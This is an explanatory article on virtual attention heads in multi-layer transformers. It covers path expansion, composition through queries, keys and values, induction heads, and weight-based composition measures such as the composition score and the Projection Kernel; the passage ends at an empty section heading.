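# Virtual attention heads and term-importance analysis in multi-layer transformers

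## Attention heads, the residual stream and the sum over paths

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, a design from 2017. Their characteristic component is the attention head, a small unit that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When one head moves information that an earlier head has already moved, the pair behaves like an additional head that isn't in the model's code. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this a virtual attention head in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They also devised term-importance analysis, which measures how much the routes through one head, through two heads and so on improve a model's predictions.

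Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside a trained model from its weights and internal values. It covers transformers with at most two layers, and its main method is to rewrite the model algebraically as a sum in which each term corresponds to a single route from an input token to the prediction.

### From token to loss

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each position in the text with 768 numbers (Taylor, 2024, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*). The embedding matrix W_E has a column of 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry, and the model converts each token into numbers by looking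 up its column.

From then on every position keeps its own vector of 768 numbers, and this running vector is the residual stream. Layers add to it and never overwrite it:

x_i^l = x_i^(l−1) + (outputs of layer l's attention heads at position i) + (output of layer l's MLP at position i)

Here x_i^l is the stream at position i after layer l, and x_i^0 is the embedding. The stream after each layer is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Current models still work this way, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from the same equation.

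The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Only attention heads move information from one position to another.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream at each position into 50,257 logits, one score for each candidate next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A model that guessed uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats. *Sampling via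 Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) equates a loss of 2 nats with choosing uniformly among about seven tokens. Even a drop of 0.1 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has risen by about a tenth.

### What one head does

A layer contains several heads, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. The heads work independently, and each adds its own output to the stream. The usual code hides this because it concatenates the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks of columns, one block W_O for each head, so the product becomes a sum of smaller products, each involving a single head. Both methods give exactly the same result, but the usual code uses the concatenated version because one large multiplication is faster on real hardware.

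A single head takes three steps. It multiplies the stream vector at every position j by a value matrix W_V, which shrinks 768 numbers to 64. For each position i it forms a weighted average of these short vectors, with weights A_ij. It then multiplies by W_O, which expands the average back to 768 numbers. In one line, the output of head h at position i is

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The product W_O W_V is the OV matrix, W_OV. It determines what information the head moves and in what form the information arrives, and it is fixed after training. Although W_OV is 768 by 768, its rank is at most 64, so one head can carry information from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream.

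The weights A_ij form the attention pattern, a table with one row for each position and one column for each position it can draw on. Unlike the OV matrix, the pattern depends on the text. The matrices W_Q and W_K produce a query for position i and a key for position j, and their dot product is the attention score x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. The product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K is called the QK matrix. In practice, the code divides the scores by the square root of the head's width, rules out positions later than i, and applies a softmax along each row, so that the remaining weights in the row are positive and add up to one.

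So where a head attends and what it moves depend on different weights. Elhage and colleagues write this separation with a tensor product:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x

Stacking the stream vectors of all positions gives one long column x, which the head multiplies by the large matrix A ⊗ W_OV. This matrix is formed by replacing each number A_ij in the attention pattern with a copy of W_OV scaled by that number. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) write out this block form in the course notes *Formulation*. In a text of two tokens, the first position can attend only to itself, so its row in A is (1, 0). If the second row is (0.3, 0.7), the head's output at the second position is 0.3 W_OV x_1 + 0.7 W_OV x_2. A mixes positions in the same way for all 768 channels, and W_OV transforms the channels in the same way at every position.

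What makes the notation worth learning is one rule, (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD. Position matrices multiply with position matrices, channel matrices with channel matrices. With Id for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the three steps of a head are (Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V), and the rule collapses them into A ⊗ W_O W_V. (The order of the factors is a matter of convention. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use row vectors, so the same matrix appears there as W_V W_O.)

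The clean split between A and W_OV is a property of standard attention that other designs can drop. Many models encode word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. The values are not rotated, so the formula A ⊗ W_OV still holds. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, rotate the values as well. What a head moves then depends on the distance between the tokens, so the algebra needs a separate term, with its own OV matrix, for each distance. They note that DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 language model, uses the same operation for separate engineering reasons.

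### Freezing the attention patterns

Standard attention still makes it hard to treat the model as a sum of simple routes. The attention pattern A depends on the stream, and a head multiplies the two together, so doubling an input vector does not simply double the output. Elhage and colleagues get round this with a thought experiment that is also easy to carry out. The model is run twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run A is fixed, so each head only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results. Without MLPs and normalization, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

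On the original text, the second run, with frozen attention patterns, gives the same logits as the first. If a researcher removes a head's output during a frozen run, later heads still attend where they did before, so the removal only has effects that pass through OV matrices. The linear function is specific to one text, because a different text produces different attention patterns.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses the same separation in experiments on looped transformers, which pass the stream through the same layers several times. In one test, the model has to follow arrows between letters. The first input contains C→D and starts at C, so the answer is D. The second contains A→B and C→E and starts at A, so the answer is B. If the second run is given the first run's attention pattern, the head should read the second input's record for C and produce E. Transplanting the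 head's whole output should produce D instead, because that output carries the first input's content. The study concludes that patterns can steer which content a head selects while the patched run keeps its own values.

### One layer as a sum of paths

The 2021 analysis makes its algebra exact by leaving out MLPs, biases and layer normalization. Dropping the MLPs is the most drastic step, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on them a major weakness. Dropping biases, the constants that layers add to their results, loses nothing in principle, because an extra stream dimension that always equals one can do the same job. The models they trained did use layer normalization, which rescales the stream each time a layer reads it. Most of this operation can be folded into neighbouring weights, but the scaling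 factor varies with the input, a complication that grows in deeper models.

What remains, for one layer, is an embedding, a set of heads that add to the stream, and an unembedding. As a product of three factors, the logits for a text t are

T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id ⊗ W_E) t

The Id inside the middle bracket is the residual stream, passing the embedding along untouched. Multiplying out the bracket gives

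T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor for each stage of the model into a sum with one term for each route through the model. A layer with twelve heads therefore yields thirteen terms, whose contributions to the logits add up.

The first term is the direct path, which runs from embedding to unembedding without passing through any head. Its position factor is the identity, so it can use only the current token, and at best it can predict from bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. For example, it can raise the logit for "Obama" after "Barack". In a model with no layers, this term is the whole model. Once heads are present, it tends to cover the bigram statistics that the other terms don't capture.

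Each remaining term belongs to one head and involves three tokens. The matrix W_U W_OV W_E has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion entries, and each entry is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A matrix of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives how strongly one token attends to another. Together, the two matrices describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which the current token B attends back to an earlier A, and this changes the logit of C as the next token. Much of this is copying, in which a head raises the probability of the token it attends to. By an eigenvalue measure that Elhage and colleagues consider good but imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copy.

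The factored form also produces recognizable mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV matrix connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay" regardless of which token attends to "keep".

A one-layer model is more than a table of bigrams and skip-trigrams, because the weights in each row of A add up to one, so a token that attracts more attention takes it away from the others. Consider four-token texts in which the first token is "red" or "blue", the second is "left" or "right", the third is always "so", and the last is "yes" after red-left or blue-right and "no" otherwise. Skip-trigrams would have to give each of the first two tokens a fixed score in favour of "yes", with positive totals for red-left and blue-right and negative totals for red-right and blue-left.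 No such scores exist, because both pairs of texts contain the same four words and so have the same combined total. Two attention heads can solve the task. The first attends almost entirely to "blue" when it is present and writes nothing; otherwise it attends to the second token and writes "yes" for "left" and "no" for "right". The second attends to "red" in the same way, and when "red" is absent it writes "no" for "left" and "yes" for "right". Path expansion is still exact for each text given its attention patterns, but the interaction between the tokens is in those patterns, which the sum treats as fixed.

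Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, shows the terms from separate heads adding up in a trained model. The training texts name two people and then repeat one of them, and the model has to output the other. A one-layer model with a single head gave each name a probability of about one half. With two heads it was right every time. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names and the other wrote roughly their difference, so the wrong name nearly cancelled in the logits. Adhikari says the task is beyond skip-trigrams, but that is true only if the skip-trigrams ignore position. A table that included positions could add the first two names and subtract the third. Accuracy fell to about 70 percent when Adhikari trained the model without position information.

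Once the logits are written as a sum, an obvious way to study a term is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a computation to see how the output changes. In a one-layer model, setting a head's output to zero deletes exactly one term. In a two-layer model, zeroing a first-layer head affects more than one term, because its output goes to the unembedding and also into every second-layer head.

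## How two attention heads combine into a virtual head

In a two-layer attention-only model, the first-layer heads add their outputs to the residual stream and the second-layer heads read the sum. The formula for the logits gains one more bracket:

T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ A2 ⊗ W_OV2) (Id + Σ A1 ⊗ W_OV1) (Id ⊗ W_E) t

Here A1 and W_OV1 belong to a head in layer 1, A2 and W_OV2 belong to a head in layer 2, and each sum runs over the heads of its layer. Layer 1 acts first, so it stands on the right. Multiplying out the two middle brackets gives four groups of terms:

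T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t

  + Σ (A1 ⊗ W_U W_OV1 W_E) t

  + Σ (A2 ⊗ W_U W_OV2 W_E) t

  + Σ Σ (A2A1 ⊗ W_U W_OV2 W_OV1 W_E) t

The top line is the direct path, and the next two lines have the same form as the head terms of a one-layer model. Only the bottom line is new, and it has one term for every pair of a layer-1 head and a layer-2 head. Each of these pair terms is a virtual attention head. With twelve heads in each layer, the full sum has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, of which 144 are virtual heads.

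### A pattern and a matrix of its own

The rule for multiplying tensor products turns (A2 ⊗ W_OV2)(A1 ⊗ W_OV1) into (A2A1) ⊗ (W_OV2 W_OV1). The pair therefore has the same form as an ordinary head, with A2A1 as its attention pattern and W_OV2 W_OV1 as its OV matrix.

The entry of A2A1 in row i and column j is Σ_k A2_ik A1_kj. The layer-1 head moves information from position j to position k, the layer-2 head moves it from k to i, and the sum covers every intermediate position k. The entries are nonnegative and each row sums to one, because each row is a weighted average of rows of A1, which have the same properties. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, use the same fact for stacks of any depth. They also note that the product of the patterns depends on the input while the product of the weight matrices does not, just as in a single head.

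Suppose two heads each put 0.8 of their attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the present one. Their virtual head puts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on the token two back, because both heads must attend to the previous token to reach it. It puts 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 on the token one back, since either head can attend to the previous token while the other attends to the present one. The remaining 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 falls on the present token. The virtual head therefore attends mostly two tokens back, although neither head does so on its own. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but saw none that attend two back. They suggest that virtual heads may already serve whatever purpose attending two tokens back would have. Composition also blurs the attention pattern. A chain of three such heads would put only 0.512 on the token three back and spread the rest over nearer ones.

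The pair's OV matrix, W_OV2 W_OV1, can be written in full as W_O2 (W_V2 W_O1) W_V1. In a model with GPT-2's dimensions, the middle product W_V2 W_O1 is only 64 by 64, so the rank of the whole matrix is at most 64, the head dimension. A virtual head therefore cannot carry more dimensions than an ordinary head, and it may carry far fewer. The middle product is an example of what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, the effective connection between two parts of a model that communicate only through the residual stream. If the layer-2 head's value matrix maps every direction in which the layer-1 head writes to zero, the middle product is zero and the virtual head contributes nothing, although its term still appears in the expansion.

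It isn't obvious in advance how many of the 144 are empty in this way. Each head reads from and writes to small subspaces, so one head can easily miss what another writes. But Taylor observes that the heads of one layer combined have about as many dimensions as the stream (12 × 64 = 768 in the smallest GPT-2). If each of them writes something substantial, a fair number of heads in the next layer must read some of it.

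A virtual head can also cancel an earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues. They suspect that these heads clear space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read. If a layer-2 head did this perfectly, A2 would be the identity and W_OV2 would be minus the identity on the relevant directions. The virtual head it forms with a layer-1 head would then be −A1 ⊗ W_U W_OV1 W_E, which exactly cancels the layer-1 head's own term.

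Unlike an ordinary head, a virtual head has no query, key, value or output weights of its own. Each head in the two-layer model is part of twelve virtual heads, so training can't adjust one of the 144 virtual heads without affecting others.

### Composition through queries and keys

A layer-2 head reads the residual stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the output of a layer-1 head can enter through any of them. Elhage and colleagues call the three cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. In Q- and K-composition, the earlier head affects where the later head attends. Virtual heads come from V-composition, where the earlier head affects what information the later head moves.

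Attention scores have a path expansion of their own. Let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j. After a first layer with a single head, the stream at that position is x_j = e_j + Σ_k A1_jk W_OV1 e_k. Putting this into the layer-2 score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, and leaving position information aside, gives four terms:

e_iᵀ W_QK e_j  (no composition)

  + Σ_k A1_ik (W_OV1 e_k)ᵀ W_QK e_j  (Q-composition)

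  + Σ_k A1_jk e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV1 e_k  (K-composition)

  + Σ_k Σ_l A1_ik A1_jl (W_OV1 e_k)ᵀ W_QK W_OV1 e_l  (both)

With twelve heads in layer 1, the query and the key each have thirteen parts, so a single score is the sum of 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues write each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. The pattern A_q describes how information moved to the query position, the pattern A_k describes how it moved to the key position, and W scores the match between the two.

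The scores expand into separate terms as the logits do, but the attention weights don't, because the softmax that produces them is nonlinear. If a position attends to two tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. When an earlier head adds 2 to one token's score, that token's weight rises to 0.88. When another earlier head adds 2 more, the weight rises to 0.98. The two heads contributed equally to the score, but the first appears to move 0.38 of the attention and the second 0.10. Adding the heads in the opposite order would swap these figures, so neither head has a fixed share of A2. For this reason, Q- and K-composition, which change a later head's pattern rather than move information a second time, do not reduce to an extra head with a pattern and a matrix.

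Freezing the attention patterns puts all Q- and K-composition inside A2, where it affects the layer-2 head's own term and all twelve of its virtual heads at once. Taylor counts ten types of term in a two-layer model when queries, keys and values are all expanded, and four of them combine two or three kinds of composition. Taylor notes that this fuller expansion is not exact because of the softmax.

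*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traces a case of K-composition in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. One of the model's heads tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated remark about having "a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at the position of "a". The later head's keys read this information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. This replacement tests only the query side, and the evidence for the earlier head's role is what its OV matrix writes. The case shows that reading an attention pattern as a link between two words can be misleading.

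Composition through queries and keys can dominate in very small models as well. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to name the person whose name isn't repeated. The first head gathers information about the earlier names at the position of the repeated name, and the second head uses it mainly through its queries and keys.

### Why induction heads need K-composition

Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use composition mostly to build induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If the text contains A B and later another A, an induction head raises the logit of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define these heads by that behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

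A virtual head cannot perform induction by going back to the earlier A, stepping forward to B, and bringing B to the present position, because the causal mask stops positions from attending to later ones. A2_ik is zero unless k ≤ i, and A1_kj is zero unless j ≤ k, so the sum in A2A1 includes only intermediate positions k between the source j and the destination i (j ≤ k ≤ i). Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, state this property of virtual heads and draw the consequence for induction. The earlier A comes just before B, so it does not lie between B and the present token and cannot store information about B.

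Heads can read information about B only from B's position or a later one, so some head has to attend to B's position because of the token before it. The plain score e_iᵀ W_QK e_j contains no information about the token before j, but the K-composition term can add it.

Take the text P Q R P, after which the model should predict Q:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from position 2 to position 1 and writes W_OV1 e_P into the stream at position 2. The stream there now holds Q together with a trace of P.
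2. In layer 2, the last position forms its query from P. The K-composition term for position 2 is e_Pᵀ W_QK W_OV1 e_P, which is large if the matrix W_QK W_OV1 gives high scores to matching tokens. The head attends from position 4 to position 2.
3. The layer-2 head's OV matrix copies Q from position 2, which raises the logit of Q.

Q passes through only one OV matrix on its way to the logits. In the expansion this is a single-head term, A2 ⊗ W_U W_OV2 W_E, and the previous-token head affects it only through the attention weights in A2. The same two heads do form a virtual head, but it is rather useless for this purpose. A2 connects position 4 to position 2 and A1 connects position 2 to position 1, so the virtual head attends to the earlier P and brings back the token that the model has just read.

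Taylor calls the K-composed pair a "virtual induction head", but it is not a virtual head in the sense of A2A1 ⊗ W_OV2 W_OV1.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions. In every induction head of their model, the two matrices that the mechanism depends on, one for matching tokens and one for copying them, had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as the account predicts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports similar wiring in GPT-2 small, where previous-token heads in the fifth and sixth layers write into subspaces from which induction heads compute their keys.

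In larger models, induction heads can match tokens that are similar but not identical. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its queries and keys match the vowel sound, and its OV matrix copies in the same way as in a head that matches identical tokens.

The one alternative to K-composition is Q-composition, which can work if a model keeps position information in the stream. An earlier head finds the previous A and brings its position back, and a later head then forms a query for the position after that A. The models in the 2021 study add position information only immediately before computing queries and keys, so heads can't pass it along this way.

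### Can one layer do the same?

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that for a single layer to do induction on a text of n tokens, the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and a constant embedding dimension, with precision that grows like log n.

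In the proof, Alice holds a string of k bits, and Bob holds the position of the one bit he needs. They build a text that alternates between Bob's symbols and Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he needs and zeros before the others, and the text ends with another question mark. A model that does induction must then output the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer model, each head computes a weighted average over the text, which splits into a part that depends only on Alice's tokens and a part that depends only on Bob's. Alice can therefore summarize her part in one short message per head, and Bob can work out the rest. But Bob needs a message of at least k bits to be able to recover an arbitrary bit, so the summaries, and therefore the model, must grow with k. The argument fails if an earlier layer has a previous-token head, because that head writes Bob's symbols into the positions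 of Alice's bits and the average no longer splits this way.

The theorem describes how size must grow, but it is not much of an obstacle at ordinary sizes. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits multiply to about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens in the 2021 models' context window. Training experiments are better evidence that one layer is poorly suited to induction. Xu and colleagues trained models with about 20 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on random sequences with repeats. A standard two-layer model learned induction perfectly, while a standard one-layer model had great difficulty.

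They then changed the attention mechanism so that each head can mix a position's key with the previous position's key, and likewise for values. A head can then pair the previous position's key with the present position's value, which provides the shift that induction requires without using another layer. Adding the shifted key that the single layer had lacked let the one-layer model learn the task perfectly, and much faster than the standard two-layer model.

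Induction heads matter beyond toy models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form in models with more than one layer in a narrow window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Most of the models' in-context learning, measured as the improvement in loss from early to late tokens in a text, appears in the same window. They have causal evidence, including ablations, that induction heads produce most of that improvement in small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

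### How many virtual heads there are

With more layers, V-composition can link more than two heads. At each layer, a path either passes through one of the H heads or stays in the residual stream, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths. A path of order n passes through n heads, each in a different layer. There are C(L,n) ways to choose n of the L layers and H choices of head in each, which gives C(L,n)·H^n paths of order n. Dong and colleagues obtained the same count by treating the residual stream as an extra head whose pattern and matrix are both the identity.

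The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads. Counting only its attention paths gives:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| any number | about 2.3 × 10^13 |

More than three quarters of all the paths run through eleven or twelve heads.

These numbers are one reason Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. The number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, the number of two-head virtual heads grows roughly with its square, and the number of three-head ones with its cube. A deep model therefore has far more virtual heads than ordinary ones that could each add a little predictive power. But the virtual heads can't vary independently, because all 9,504 two-head matrices are products of the same 144 OV matrices, and each head takes part in 132 of the pairs.

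Their other reason is that some tasks are small. An ordinary head has one attention pattern and can move 64 dimensions of information along it. That is a lot of capacity for detecting a text's tense, or for using earlier pronouns to tell whether it is in the first, second or third person. A virtual head adds no parameters, and it can be as narrow as the overlap between the dimensions one head writes to and those the other reads from.

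Composition also produces patterns that would be hard for a single head to learn. In "When the pilot landed, she called home", one head could attend from the comma to "pilot", and a later head could attend from "called" to the comma. Together they attend from "called" to "pilot", the subject of the previous clause. The comma lies between the two words, as the mask requires. Elhage and colleagues give this as an example of what virtual heads could do, but they only speculate that virtual heads are important in larger models. In their two-layer model, virtual heads lowered the loss only slightly.

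## Estimating composition from the weights alone

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 9,504 two-head virtual heads by running the model is slow, and the results depend on the texts chosen. Estimating composition from the weights is faster, and the weights are the same for every text. The product of two heads' matrices is large only if the later head reads directions in which the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues based a composition score on this and used it to choose which connections to study in their two-layer model.

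### The composition score

The score measures the size of a matrix W by its Frobenius norm, ||W||_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an earlier head's matrix W and a later head's matrix W', it is

CS(W', W) = ||W'W||_F / (||W'||_F ||W||_F)

Dividing by the two separate norms stops a head from scoring highly just because its weights are large, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. The earlier matrix is always W_OV1. The later matrix depends on where the earlier head's output enters:

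| Type of composition | Later matrix W' |
|---|---|
| V-composition | W_OV2 |
| K-composition | W_QK2 |
| Q-composition | W_QK2ᵀ |

The Q case needs the transpose because the query multiplies W_QK from the left in the attention score. In the V case, the numerator is the norm of the virtual head's OV matrix.

An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries and keys at once, through the product W_OV1ᵀ W_QK2 W_OV1. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) proves that the normalized size of this product is at most the smaller of the K-composition and Q-composition scores.

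Two heads can overlap by chance, so the scores need a baseline. In a space of d dimensions, two randomly oriented unit vectors have an average squared dot product of 1/d, so two randomly oriented matrices have an average squared score of 1/d, whatever their rank. With 768 dimensions, this gives a score of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimated the baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it. After subtraction, a score of zero means the overlap is at chance level, and a negative score means the later head reads less of the earlier head's output than expected by chance.

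### The 2021 result and its correction

In the two-layer model, the scores showed significant K-composition but no significant Q- or V-composition. The K-composition was between a single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads. Most pairs of heads scored well below random matrices, so Elhage and colleagues described the remaining heads as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

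The score also takes little enough compute to measure throughout training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition between the first and second layers of a small model. Two second-layer heads eventually become induction heads, and in later stages their K-composition scores with first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads fall.

However, the 2021 diagram of composition scores was wrong. After publication, Chris Olah, a co-author, reported a bug in a library the team had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. The library reordered the factors of a product so that it could work with a 64 by 64 matrix instead of a 768 by 768 one. This is valid for computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB as for BA. But the library also did it for the Frobenius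 norm, which can differ between the two. For example, let A be a 2 by 2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner, and let B have its only nonzero entry, also a 1, in the top left. Then AB is zero and BA is not, although both have a trace of zero and only zero eigenvalues. Olah suggests that the programmer may have mistakenly applied the eigenvalue rule to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm.

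For K-composition, the team meant to compute ||W_Q2ᵀ W_K2 W_O1 W_V1||_F. The library instead computed one of these:

||W_K2 W_O1 W_V1 W_Q2ᵀ||_F  or  ||W_V1 W_Q2ᵀ W_K2 W_O1||_F

Both versions contain the factor W_V1 W_Q2ᵀ, which the intended product does not. This factor is large when the earlier head's values and the later head's queries read the same directions of the residual stream. This happens in induction, where the previous-token head moves a token's identity and the induction head's query matches on that identity. The mistaken measure therefore responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

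In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already described similar heads in other two-layer models, where those heads presumably let induction heads match further back than one token.

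The bug affected only this diagram, including its V-composition scores. For those scores, the reordering brings in W_V1 W_O2, the overlap between what the later head writes and what the earlier head reads. Information never travels from the later head to the earlier one, so the original V scores were poor evidence for setting virtual heads aside. Olah doesn't mention V-composition among the additions in his correction. The team's other evidence on virtual heads is a measurement of the loss, which comes from running the model and does not depend on the diagram.

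### How large singular values dominate the score

Even a correctly computed score has weaknesses, as Yamagiwa and colleagues show with the singular value decomposition. This writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ_j s_j u_j v_jᵀ

Each component reads the stream along one direction v_j, multiplies the result by a strength s_j, the singular value, and writes along another direction u_j. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such components. Let p_j be a component's share of the matrix's total squared strength, s_j² / Σ s². With primes marking the later head, the score becomes

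CS² = Σ_i Σ_j p'_i p_j (v'_i · u_j)²

The dot products measure how well the later head's reading directions line up with the earlier head's writing directions, and the shares weight these dot products, so a few strong directions can outweigh all the others. Suppose two heads have 64 equally strong components each, and the later head reads exactly the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier one writes to. Their score is only 0.125. If instead each head has one component ten times as strong as each of its other 63, and only the two strong directions line up, the score is about 0.61.

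Another objection is that the score can change when the model's behaviour does not. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between W' and W leaves their product unchanged, but generally changes the separate norms in the denominator. Stretching some directions and shrinking others has this effect, though rotations don't. Researchers often simplify a model's weights before analysing them, for example by folding the scales of layer normalization into neighbouring matrices, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that such preprocessing changes the scores substantially. In GPT-2 small, OV norms grow and QK norms shrink from early to late layers. The model's V-composition scores tend to be lower where the denominator is larger (rank correlation −0.386), so the normalization doesn't fully remove the effect of scale.

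The Frobenius norm also weights all input directions equally. It gives the root-mean-square length of a matrix's output for inputs with no preferred direction, but the vectors inside a transformer are concentrated in some directions. A high score may therefore reflect directions that rarely occur when the model processes real text.

### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a measure that ignores strengths altogether. For V-composition, it compares the subspace that the earlier head's W_O writes to with the subspace that the later head's W_V reads. Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already used. The Projection Kernel adds up the squared cosines:

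PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i

PK ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. When the subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared directions. The two pairs of heads in the example above would get 64 and 1, which reverses their order. If U and U' are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace, then PK = ||UᵀU'||_F². For random subspaces with GPT-2 small's dimensions, PK averages 64²/768, about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

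The first test used a two-layer attention-only model. The Projection Kernel was large for the two pairs that join the top two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, and small for all others. The composition score was large for only one of those two pairs, and relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures give similar rankings overall but differ sharply on the highest-ranked pairs. For output-to-value pairs, their rank correlation is 0.866 over all 9,504 pairs, but only 0.186 among pairs that rank in the top 3 percent on either measure. For queries and keys, the correlations among top-ranked pairs are slightly negative. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair can qualify by scoring high on one measure and only moderately on the other. But a researcher looking for virtual heads would start with the top-ranked pairs, where the choice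 of measure largely determines which heads appear.

Neither measure has produced a convincing list of virtual heads. When Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 strongest connections of each type, the query and key connections included many that earlier experiments had established. Only one of the 20 value connections joined two heads with known roles, and they found the diagram hard to interpret. They also tested how well each measure picks out the 36 heads with known roles in naming the person whose name isn't repeated. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score roughly 0.25, the Projection Kernel scored 0.451 for keys but only 0.289 for values. The composition score scored 0.352 for keys and 0.215 for values. In another model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the composition score did slightly better than the Projection Kernel for values.

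The distribution of output-to-value overlaps in GPT-2 small is still far from that of random subspaces, although Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating the random distribution as a strict significance test. The heads they used for checking also come from a single task, and many virtual heads may be inactive on that task.

Many of the strongest value connections lead into one head in the fifth layer. This head attends mostly to its own position, so a virtual head formed with it moves information no further than the earlier head did. The later head may pass the information on in a new form or partly cancel it. The Projection Kernel doesn't distinguish between these effects because it leaves out the later head's output matrix.

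### Narrow channels between heads

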